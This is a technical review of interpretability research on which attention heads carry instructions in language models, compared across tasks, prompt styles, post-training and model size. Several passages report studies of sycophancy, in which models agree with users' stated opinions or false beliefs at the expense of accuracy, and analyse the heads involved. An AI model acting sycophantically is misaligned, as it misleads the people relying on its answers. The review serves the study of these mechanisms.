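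Layers 6 to 9 fit this prediction, since the similarity there is lower in the post-trained models than in the base model at every width. The drop at *k* = 1 could be trivial, because the scores of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.286 could be 3/6, 2/6 and 2/7 if six or seven heads were active in each model. The wider traces are better evidence. At *k* = 3, the base model's active heads are identical for both instructions, while the similarity in the DPO model is 0.679. With 64 heads in these layers, that score requires at least 28 active heads, at least nine of them active under only one instruction.

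Layers 10 to 15 don't fit this pattern. At *k* = 2, the similarity between the two head profiles in these layers rises from 0.577 in the base model to 0.750 after SFT and 0.826 after DPO. The base model's score requires at least 11 heads to be active under only one of the two instructions, so the base model already uses different late heads for antonyms and comparatives. By this measure, it does so more than the post-trained models. At *k* = 3, the base and DPO models are close, at 0.806 and 0.769. Post-training may have moved some of the divergence from the late layers to the middle ones, but calling post-training "indispensable" is too strong.

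The patching results are also evidence against it. The 1B base model gained at least as much from a patched instruction vector as the DPO version did, so its later layers can evidently use the vector to some extent.

Each trend comes from only one series of models, and the SFT and DPO models' scores are not independent evidence because the DPO model was built from the SFT model. The active heads could also have changed because post-training made the model better at one of the tasks.

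Studies of other models mostly find that instruction tuning adjusts heads the base model already uses. Yang and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because the lexical task heads they studied are specific to what the prompt asks for. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models also had these heads, in largely the same places and with comparable effects on the answer, but had fewer of them for most tasks. Tuning therefore seems to add more task-specific heads to those the base model already has.

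*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version head by head, on questions where a user states an opinion. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model averaged 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. This gap is exaggerated because the heads were chosen for their strength after tuning, and some will have ranked highly by luck. A line fitted across the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a more modest strengthening.

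Comparisons of connections support the same conclusion. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how an irrelevant high or low number in a prompt influences a model's estimate. Base and tuned models shared many of their top 5% of connections, but slightly fewer than the high-number and low-number circuits shared within one model. *Rewired or Gated?* studies three model families using prompts that contradict what a model has learned, and concludes that tuning preserves the circuit rather than rebuilding it. However, the tuned models were much more likely than the base models to reject a brief false statement in the prompt.

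Large changes in behaviour can occur without a new set of heads. Pandey found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs fell tenfold when Meta updated its post-training from version 3.1 to 3.3. His two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, down from 57.

None of these studies compared two instructions on the same queries before and after tuning, so they don't rule out the shift in layers 6 to 9. Repeating the adjective comparison on several pairs of base and tuned models, with split samples for each, would show whether the shift is real. Greater noise in tuned models probably doesn't explain it, since Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were about equally stable with and without instruction tuning.

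## Selecting heads by their causal effect

Participation rates show which heads lie on the traced paths, but not whether the answer depends on those heads. In causal scoring, a researcher changes the output of one head at a time and lists only the heads that affect the answer. Todd and colleagues developed a version of this method for worked examples in 2024. Davidson and colleagues extended it to written instructions and applied it to 50 datasets, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, past tenses and capital cities.

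### Scoring one head

For the antonym task, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with an antonym instruction that it answers correctly. Record each head's output at the last token of the prompt and average it over the prompts. Averaging keeps the task and mostly loses the individual words.
2. Run the model on a prompt with the same kind of query but with uninformative text in place of the instruction, and note the probability of the right answer.
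3. Repeat that run with one head's output replaced by its average from the first step, and note the probability again.

The head's score, called its causal indirect effect, is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\text{CIE}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here *y* is the first token of the right answer, *p̃* is the uninformative prompt, and *ā* is head *h*'s average output on task *t*. If "cold" has a probability of 2.0% after an uninformative prompt and 2.7% when the head's output is set to its average on the antonym task, the head scores 0.007.

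The score measures whether a head's output is enough to help, not whether the model needs the head. It also covers only what the head does at the last token, whereas a traced path can pass through heads at earlier positions. The two methods could therefore produce different lists of heads even if both are accurate.

The result depends on what counts as uninformative. Worked examples are easy to make uninformative. Shuffling the answers, so that "big" goes with "wet", keeps the prompt's format but removes the rule. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of replacement text, each similar in length and probability to the original instruction. The table shows examples of their replacements for "Create an opposing term".

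| Replacement | Example | What a high-scoring head could be supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "cabbage(path_info ===" | That there is a task, or which task it is |
| Text from Wikipedia | "Based in Toledo ," | That there is a task, or which task it is |
| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" | Mainly which task it is |

Only the last kind of text resembles a comparison of antonyms with comparatives. A head that only signals "answer with one word" would already do so under "Change to past state", so restoring its average activation from the antonym task should add little. The top heads did not differ much among the three kinds of text, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all of them. Their final list may therefore mix heads that identify the specific task with heads that respond to the presence of any task.

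### One set of heads for every task

They then ranked the heads by their average score across tasks and kept the top 20. Adding up these heads' average outputs on a task gives that task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

*A* is the set of 20 heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that contained only a query, raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instruction-tuned models scored 83% to 85% with a real instruction, so the vector reproduces much of an instruction's effect, but not all of it.

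The set of heads *A* is the same for every task *t*. The function vectors for antonyms and past tenses, for example, come from the same 20 heads, and only the average outputs differ. This design therefore can't show whether two tasks use different heads. But the vectors would not work as well as they do if each task depended entirely on its own heads, so a small shared set can evidently carry usable information about many tasks.

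### Instructions and worked examples

What the method can compare is two ways of presenting the tasks. Because instructions and worked examples shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the 3B Llama models and four in the 8B ones, Davidson and colleagues describe the two sets as mostly distinct, which is true. They also overlap far more than chance would predict. If each list were a random draw of 20 from *N* heads, the expected number in common would be

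$$\frac{20 \times 20}{N}$$

The 3B models have 672 heads (28 layers of 24) and the 8B models have 1,024, so the overlaps expected by chance are 0.60 and 0.39 heads. The observed overlaps of seven and four heads are about 12 and 10 times as large. Random lists would share seven or more heads about once in 2.5 million draws in the smaller models, and four or more about once in 2,400 in the larger ones. Even if only a quarter of the heads were realistic candidates, because the rest were in the wrong layers, the expected overlaps would be 2.4 and 1.6.

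Noise probably doesn't explain why the list for instructions shares only four to seven heads with the list for worked examples, because the instruction list hardly changed with the length of the instructions or the kind of replacement text. But Davidson and colleagues used only one random seed for each condition, so nobody knows how much the lists would change with a different sample of queries.

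The stability across lengths is also weaker evidence about wording than it seems, because each list averages over dozens of tasks. If a longer instruction recruited one extra head for antonyms and a different one for plurals, neither would be likely to reach the top 20.

The cut-off at 20 heads suits worked examples better than instructions. The top 20 heads for worked examples had average scores two to five times as high as the top 20 for instructions, which suggests that information from an instruction is spread over more heads. When many heads have similar small scores, minor differences decide which of them reach the top 20, so the overlap between the two lists could understate how much the two styles share. Scoring heads one at a time also misses those that help mainly in combination.

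Post-training did not change the number of shared heads, which was seven in both the base and tuned 3B models and four in both 8B models. It did change the depth of the heads found only with instructions. In the base models, these lay several layers deeper on average than the heads found only with examples, but in the tuned models the two groups had almost the same average depth. Instruction function vectors also worked better after tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, accuracy with them rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization. This supports a weaker version of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' claim about post-training, in which tuning strengthens an instruction signal that the base model already has.

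Davidson and colleagues also added the instruction vector and the example vector together, which usually raised accuracy above what either achieved alone. They take this as a sign that the two vectors contain different information. Their control weakens this argument, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. Part of the benefit must therefore come from adding a larger vector, whatever information it contains.

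### Using one style's heads for the other

If the two prompt styles relied on the same mechanism, heads selected with one style should work about equally well for both. Davidson and colleagues tested this by scoring each list of heads under both styles. The table shows how much each head raised the probability of the right answer, on average, in percentage points.

| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
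|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads add more when the prompt gives examples than example heads add when it gives instructions. In the tuned 3B model, for instance, the gains are 0.41 and 0.27 points, respectively. Davidson and colleagues conclude that following an instruction uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main heads for learning from examples are less useful for following instructions.

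That conclusion depends on comparing absolute scores, and the best heads have much larger effects under examples. The asymmetry reverses if each score is expressed as a fraction of the score achieved by the heads selected for that prompt style. Instruction heads achieve 16% to 25% of the example heads' score under examples, while example heads achieve 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' score under instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head scores higher under instructions, so examples do not inflate every score, but the comparison is between top heads, which score higher under examples.

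They avoid this problem in another test, which used mixed function vectors built from one style's list of heads and the other style's average outputs. Instruction heads with outputs recorded from examples mostly lost less accuracy than the opposite mixture, except when base models were tested on prompts with shuffled examples. Vectors built from the least influential heads left accuracy at the baseline, so an arbitrary list would not have worked. The safest reading is that the two lists are partly interchangeable in both directions. It is unsettled which direction works better, because the mixtures also differ in the source of their outputs, and function vectors from examples were generally more effective already.

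*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) had earlier put more emphasis on what the two styles share. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues searched CodeLlama-13B for the smallest set of connections that could evaluate Boolean expressions, once with an instruction and once with worked examples. The two circuits overlapped substantially, and each roughly matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its connections. This does not contradict Davidson and colleagues' count, because the connections involve MLP blocks as well as heads.

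### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues selected heads by their output. They took a head's output at the last token of the prompt and converted it into vocabulary scores, as the model does with its final vector. They checked whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens appeared on a list of words that describe the task. For antonyms, the list includes "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse". They counted a head as a lexical task head for a given task and prompt style if it passed this check on at least 10% of the task's prompts in that style. Head 22 of layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, produced "opposite" and "reverse" on the prompt "The antonym of push is".

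The word lists are a matter of judgement, but lists written by three other language models picked out comparable heads. Yang and colleagues counted only heads that were consistently active on prompts the model answered correctly. This keeps failed attempts at a task from being mistaken for a different mechanism.

The 73% overlap between instructions and worked examples is an average over 17 tasks. The method also produces a separate list of heads for each task, so researchers can use it to compare tasks, which they can't do with function vectors. Unrelated tasks often have distinct heads, which is some of the most direct evidence that different instructions can recruit different heads, but there are two complications.

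The comparison between tasks also changes the style of prompt, since it compares one task's heads under instructions with another task's heads under examples. The right baseline is therefore the 73% overlap that remains when only the style changes. An overlap well below 73% can be attributed to the tasks or to their different queries.

The word lists are a bigger complication because they affect which heads can qualify for more than one task. The lists for naming a park's country and naming a landmark's country are almost the same, so a head that produces "country" can easily qualify for both tasks. The lists for translation into French and into German share no words. A head that produced only "translate" would qualify for neither, and a head that handles both languages qualifies for both only if its output changes from "French" to "German". Some of the pattern across tasks therefore comes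 from the selection rule, which selects heads with task-specific outputs and can miss shared heads whose outputs are more general.

### Patching across five wordings

Yang and colleagues also tested whether these heads send the same signal when the wording of an instruction changes. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts about many countries that shared one wording, such as "What capital city does this country have?", and patched the averages into a prompt containing only a query, such as "Japan:". Because of the averaging, the patch could convey the instruction to name the capital but not the answer "Tokyo". They repeated this with five wordings of each instruction and with worked examples, always patching the same heads.

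The patched outputs had similar effects on accuracy whichever wording or style they came from. They recovered about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

As a control, they patched the same heads with outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, and this did not have the same effect. The comparison is close to a contrastive pair, because the query is still "Japan" and only the request differs. The signals were interchangeable across five wordings of one request but not across two different requests, even though related requests share some of these heads.

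Because the list of heads is fixed, the test examines what those heads send, not whether each wording would select the same list. Yang and colleagues' other results suggest that wordings differ partly in strength. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. A wording that activates the heads weakly could therefore push some of them below the 10% threshold, changing the list even though the mechanism is the same.

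They also multiplied the patched outputs by a scaling factor, and some effects appeared only when the signal was stronger than normal. In a separate experiment on writing code, they amplified the heads associated with Python while the model worked on a JavaScript problem. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python in 90% of cases. In one example, the answer stayed in JavaScript at a factor of 1, changed to Python at 6, and repeated the word "Python" at 10. These heads can therefore redirect the model, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute at their usual strength.

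Amplifying the lexical task heads also changed the outputs of later heads. Yang and colleagues identified a group of retrieval heads, whose outputs correspond to possible answers such as "Tokyo" rather than to the name of the task. As they increased the signal from the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. This is causal evidence for something like the circuit selection that Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose. But the model doesn't have to switch to a new set of heads, because the same retrieval head can change its output from "yen" to "Tokyo".

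### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies report such different overlaps because they count different heads. Yang and colleagues extracted the top 20 function-vector heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared them with their own lexical task heads, and found that the two groups shared few heads. A single model can therefore have one set of heads that varies with prompt style and another that mostly doesn't.

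The selection rules make this separation likely. A head that outputs only language names may matter a great deal for translation, but it will rank low in an average over 50 datasets because only three of them involve translation. A head that produces "opposite" may also have a small causal score of its own, because later heads still have to produce "cold". Conversely, a head can have a large effect on the answer even if its output doesn't correspond to any recognisable word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a representation of this kind.

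The choice of ranking method also affects the comparison between antonyms and comparatives. Ranking heads by their average effect over many tasks favours heads that all tasks share, while ranking them by whether their outputs name the task favours heads with task-specific outputs.

A more neutral method would score every head separately for each task, using the other task's instruction as the uninformative text. It would take a head's output from the antonym prompt, insert it while the model processes a prompt that asks for the comparative of "hot", and measure the change in the likelihood of "cold" relative to "hotter". It would then repeat the test with the tasks swapped. Davidson and colleagues' procedure needs only small changes to do this.

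### Six formatting instructions

*Weight Patching* (2026) produces a separate ranking for each of six instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The instructions are to avoid commas, include a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight parts of it, and write entirely in English capitals.

The study compares two models on the same prompt, a base model and its instruction-tuned version. It replaces one component of the base model with the tuned model's version, then measures how much of the gap between the models this closes:

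$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

*F* is the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction associated with the instruction, and the score is an average over prompts. A score of 0.1 means that one component closes a tenth of the gap. One version of the test copies a head's output, and the other copies part of its weights to test whether tuning stored the ability in that head. Both versions measure differences between the two models, so a head that the base model already uses well for an instruction would score close to zero, however important it is.

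All six instructions showed the same broad organisation. Neurons in early layers carried much of what tuning had added, heads in the middle layers gathered this information and passed it on, and neurons in later layers turned it into text. On the capitals task, removing a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. This fits the view that heads mainly transport the instruction signal, so removing them blocks it but restoring them does not create it.

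The top heads for different instructions were mostly different, and the paper describes their overlap as limited. A limited overlap can still be well above chance, as it was for the function-vector heads. It also needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated rankings for one instruction. The paper's check of a faster, approximate way of calculating the weight-based scores offers a useful comparison. The exact and approximate methods agreed on only 66% to 68% of the top 20 heads for the same instruction, so even two estimates of the same scores can disagree on about a third of the list.

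A recovery experiment provides stronger evidence of specificity, but for neurons rather than heads. The researchers took the 2,000 highest-ranked early neurons for one instruction, restored them in the base model, and tested the model on all six instructions. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction for which the neurons had been ranked, and partial on others. The researchers report no equivalent test of the heads, so the heads could be less specific than the neurons that feed into them.

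The choice of instructions limits the result too. The researchers kept only the six IFEval instructions for which the method found a reliable internal direction. These six are also compatible, since a single answer can have a title, contain no commas and be in capitals. A model could therefore run separate mechanisms for them side by side, which it cannot do for "cold" and "hotter" because following one means not following the other.

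## Removing heads to see whether they serve one instruction or many

A head that makes "cold" more likely under the antonym instruction may help just as much with "hotter" under the comparative one. Scoring heads on one task at a time cannot rule this out. A more direct check is to remove the heads found for one instruction and see whether the model can still follow the other.

### How the test works

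A researcher starts with a list of heads for each of two instructions, one asking for antonyms and the other for comparatives. The researcher then runs the model on both sets of prompts under four conditions: intact, without the antonym heads, without the comparative heads, and without a random set of heads. The accuracies below are invented. In each cell, the first number is for antonyms and the second is for comparatives.

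| Heads removed | Specific heads | Shared heads | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Antonym heads | 20%, 76% | 20%, 24% | 40%, 42% |
| Comparative heads | 75%, 22% | 26%, 20% | 41%, 38% |
| Random heads | 77%, 77% | 76%, 77% | 42%, 40% |

Li and Subramani reduce results like these to a specificity gap for each task:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

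Δ with subscript *A* and superscript *B* is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after removing the components found for task *B*, and *n* is the number of tasks. In the first column of results, removing the antonym heads lowers antonym accuracy by 60 points and removing the comparative heads lowers it by 5, so the gap is 55. The gaps in the other two columns are 6 and 1.

A small gap can mean that the two instructions share important heads or that removing any heads would have done the same harm. Removing random heads distinguishes these cases, because it does almost no damage in the "shared" column but as much as removing the listed heads in the "general damage" column.

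The random set should match the listed heads in number and in layer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows why the layer matters. In OLMo 1B, an older relative of the models that Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied, removing five heads chosen for continuing sequences such as the days of the week lowered accuracy by 81 points. All five were in layer 0, and removing five other heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. Comparing the chosen five with random heads from the whole model would probably have made them look much more special than they are.

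The gap compares two removals on the same task. Comparing two tasks after the same removal is riskier, because one task may be more fragile than the other. If any damage to the model stops it from forming antonyms, almost any set of heads will look like antonym heads.

### Six tasks and mostly shared MLP blocks

Li and Subramani ran the test on addition, Boolean expressions, identifying the recipient in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and removed the components that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits. The table shows the average specificity gap in percentage points.

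| Components removed | Circuits found with EAP-IG | Circuits found with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

A gap of 0.7 points means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. The 5.4-point gap is an average across models that varied widely, from about 13 points in the two Gemma 2 models to between −1.0 and 1.1 in the Llama and Qwen models. The heavy overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks explains much of the near-zero gap.

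MLP blocks make up so much of these circuits that the small gaps are little evidence about heads. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of them and no heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks and 29 heads. Every EAP-IG circuit in the main comparison contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks. A model that has lost that many is unlikely to do any task well, so the gap would probably be near zero even if the heads were perfectly specific.

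The same counts show a problem with the random control. Li and Subramani drew random components from outside each circuit, aiming to match its number of heads and MLP blocks but not their layers. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two outside it to draw from. The random sets must therefore have contained fewer MLP blocks than the circuits. Removing the EAP-IG circuits lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy, but the mismatch probably inflates that figure.

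The appendix allows a rough estimate of the overlap between heads alone. Because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains every MLP block, it shares all the MLP blocks in any other task's circuit. It shares an average of 26 components with another circuit, and about 18 of these must be MLP blocks. That leaves seven or eight shared heads, out of 29 for addition and about 40 for the other task, which is a similarity of about 0.12. Two random lists of those sizes would share one or two of the model's 672 heads. So the tasks share more heads than they would by chance, but most of their heads are different.

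Only three heads belong to all six circuits in that model. One of them, head 18 of layer 15, directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% to the names in the recipient task. It evidently takes in different information in each task.

Li and Subramani came closest to testing heads when they divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. The shared part was mostly MLP blocks, while heads appeared mainly in the exclusive parts. Removing a task's exclusive components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as its own. This is only weak evidence against task-specific heads, because for three of the six tasks, removing the exclusive components did little more damage than removing random ones. Addition was an exception, since removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition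 and 25% on other tasks. Even that may not be due to heads, because the addition circuits in the Llama models include MLP blocks that other circuits lack. To settle this, they would need to remove the heads while leaving all the MLP blocks in place.

Their results also cast doubt on counting which components recur across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the analysis with features, which are directions in the residual stream identified by a separately trained network. Removing the 256 features that recurred across recipient prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each prompt made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Similarly, a head that takes part in every antonym prompt might be responding to the fixed wording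 around the adjective.

### Heads for arithmetic and heads for everything

Stronger evidence for specific heads comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, who removed only heads. Testing every head in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 1,024 evaluations. They instead removed many random groups of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted

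$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

*y* lists the accuracies, and *β*₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. Each row of *Φ* records which heads were missing in one run, *x* lists the effect of removing each head, and *ε* is what the other terms don't explain, including interactions between heads. A regression that favours solutions with few nonzero effects then identifies the heads that matter most. The method took 100 or 200 evaluations for each task in that model.

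They then removed the top five heads for each skill. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the skill itself and on four general multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Maths problems | General, without maths heads | Programming | General, without programming heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
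| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |

These figures compare different tasks after the same removal, so a larger drop could just mean that a task is easier to disrupt. A maths word problem takes several steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one letter. However, in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with word problems also lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60 points, and Bair and colleagues scored the arithmetic as multiple choice too. The length and format of the answers therefore can't explain the result for maths.

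Two of the five heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for about 35 points of the drop on word problems, which fits earlier research that found they attend to the two numbers in a sum. The other three are less certain, because with 100 evaluations the method recovered only a third of the five heads that rank highest when each head is removed separately.

Whether a head counts as specific depends on which tasks a researcher compares. Heads that read the numbers in a sum are specific to arithmetic when the other task is a reading question, but "add these" and "multiply these" would probably both need them. Similarly, a head could be specific to adjectives but contribute equally to producing antonyms and comparatives. Comparing distant skills shows that specialised heads exist, but not how narrowly each one is specialised.

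Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", which affect many skills at once. Removing head 29 of layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. The damaged model kept returning the same function for detecting prime numbers when given programming problems. Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads before measuring specificity, which partly explains the small general losses in the table. The table is good evidence that some important heads are specific, but it doesn't show what share of important heads are.

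All the universal heads they list are in the first two layers. Some early heads may therefore be active for any instruction, which would help explain why antonyms and comparatives shared so many early heads in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' comparison. But which heads are universal seems to depend on the method. None of the three that Bair and colleagues report for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B is among the three that all of Li and Subramani's circuits shared in the base version.

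### The same situation under three system prompts

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) make a comparison closer to the adjective pair in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations that pressure the responder to agree. In each situation, the system prompt told the model to play a person who wants harmony, wants approval or fears conflict. The situation stayed the same across the prompts, as "hot" does under the antonym and comparative instructions, but the prompts differ in far more than one word.

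The researchers removed each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Removing 26 of the heads had a selectively larger effect under the harmony prompt, and no head was selective for either of the other two prompts. The results section describes a largely shared set of heads, which summarizes these numbers better than the abstract's phrase "distinct attention circuitry".

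Even the 26 heads may not be specialised. Jain and colleagues divided the effect of removing a head under one prompt by its average effect under the other two. They found many heads that looked selective for harmony and none that looked selective for approval or conflict avoidance. This pattern would also appear if removing any head changed the predictions more under the harmony prompt. Dividing each effect by the average effect of all heads under the same prompt would correct for this. The specialised heads also contribute little, since removing all the highest-priority harmony heads together had less than 5% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output.

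### When removing a head gives the wrong answer

Removing a head changes the residual stream that later heads read, and some of them may compensate by changing their outputs. If they do, the model behaves almost as before, and the removed head looks unimportant even though the model normally relies on it. In a specificity test, an antonym head with a good backup would appear to serve neither instruction.

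Xu gives a clear example in Pythia 1B, on the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence. Removing five heads that attend to the subject's name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing five that attend to the recipient's name raised it by 7, so these heads seemed unnecessary or even slightly harmful. But removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, from 90% to 38%, and on average the model then preferred the wrong name. Removing the second group therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the first was already missing. Xu classes the second group as mere correlates of the task, which is fair for the intact model but overlooks their contribution when the first group is removed.

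Jain and colleagues also tested pairs of heads. For some pairs, removing both heads did little more harm than removing one, and they suggest that the heads compensate for each other. This interpretation seems wrong, because if two heads could stand in for each other, removing both should do far more harm than removing either alone. The result makes more sense if the two heads work in sequence, so that removing either one disrupts the same process. A pair in layer 22 is a better candidate for mutual compensation, since removing both heads did substantially more harm than removing either alone.

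Results can also depend on whether a head's output is replaced with zero or with an average. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages and found almost the same pattern. The falls in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the specificity gaps rose only slightly, to 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 for MLP blocks. This agreement is less reassuring for tests on a handful of heads, because removing Li and Subramani's circuits takes out so many MLP blocks that the model may fail whichever replacement is used.

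The choice between zeroing a head's output and replacing it with an average could matter more for a head that attends mostly to the first token. Such a head adds nearly the same small vector to every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes. Bair and colleagues used zeros, and one of the universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B attends overwhelmingly to the first token. That head may supply a constant that every task needs without helping to choose an answer.

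Removing heads can also have an effect that accuracy doesn't show. On a task where OLMo 1B must complete a date range with a later year, Xu removed five heads that attend to the starting year. Accuracy fell by less than one point, but the average logit advantage of valid years over invalid ones fell from 5.0 to 3.0. The heads contributed to the right answer, but the model almost always had enough margin to answer correctly without them. For the adjective pair, the difference between the logits of "cold" and "hotter" would be a more sensitive measure than whether the model answers "cold".

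### Attending to the right word without helping

Several methods select heads by where they attend, assuming that a head that attends to the relevant word also uses it. Xu tested this assumption on four tasks in three models by removing heads with the expected attention pattern. As a control, he removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeating the random selection ten times for the main comparisons.

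In one task, the prompt names two people and their cities, then asks where one of them lives. Xu selected five heads in Pythia 1B because they attended to the right city, but they interfered with the task. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The selected heads attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token.

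Attention patterns can also reveal heads that are necessary for a task. In the date task, removing the five selected heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads had no effect. Attention patterns are therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but only an intervention can show whether those heads help, hinder or do nothing.

The reverse error also occurs. Head 7 of layer 30, which Jain and colleagues found to be the most specific by removal, did not stand out on any of their measures of attention. Path tracing is prone to both errors because it follows the strongest attention links. It also requires that a path favour the correct answer, which should screen out some harmful heads but can't recover heads that the attention rule missed.

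### Larger models and longer lists of heads

A list of ten heads may cover most of a behaviour in a small model and much less of it in a large one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 models from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Each model receives a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with the answer already filled in. It then answers a second question about chess. The effect is how much the second answer shifts when the first is changed from "No" to "Yes". The two conversations differ only in that token, so any difference inside the model must come from it.

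Armstrong ranked the heads on one set of topics and tested the top ten on another. He copied their outputs from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measured what fraction of the effect this reproduced. In a separate test, he knocked out the same heads and measured what fraction of the effect remained.

| Model | Reproduced by ten heads | Remaining without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1.07 | −0.17 |
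| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1.06 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 1.24 | −0.27 |

Among instruction-tuned models, the top ten heads account for a smaller share of the effect as model size increases, from 100% or more in the three smallest to 28–40% in the two largest. Ten random heads never accounted for more than 10%. The share exceeds 100% when the remaining heads counteract the effect, which is also why removing the top ten makes the effect negative.

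The share depends on tuning as well as model size. Instruction tuning lowered it from 1.06 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger difference than the one between the tuned 7B and 72B models. The two tuned Qwen3-4B models in the table come from the same base model, yet ten heads carry 0.69 of the effect in one and 1.24 in the other.

Ten heads are also about 1% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.2% of the 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B. An effect is still very concentrated if 0.2% of the heads carry 40% of it. But removing ten heads from each model in a specificity test could break a task in the 8B model and barely affect it in the 70B one. Researchers comparing models of different sizes should choose lists of heads that account for the same share of the effect, even if the lists differ in length.

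Bair and colleagues conclude the opposite, that larger models concentrate skills more strongly in a few heads, but their results only partly support this. The loss of maths accuracy grows from Llama-3.2-1B to the 3B model but not from the 3B to the 8B model, and it is smaller in Qwen-2.5-14B than in either smaller Qwen model. The loss in percentage points also depends on the model's initial accuracy, since a model that solves few problems has little accuracy to lose. The two studies measure different behaviours in different ways, so neither establishes a general rule about size.

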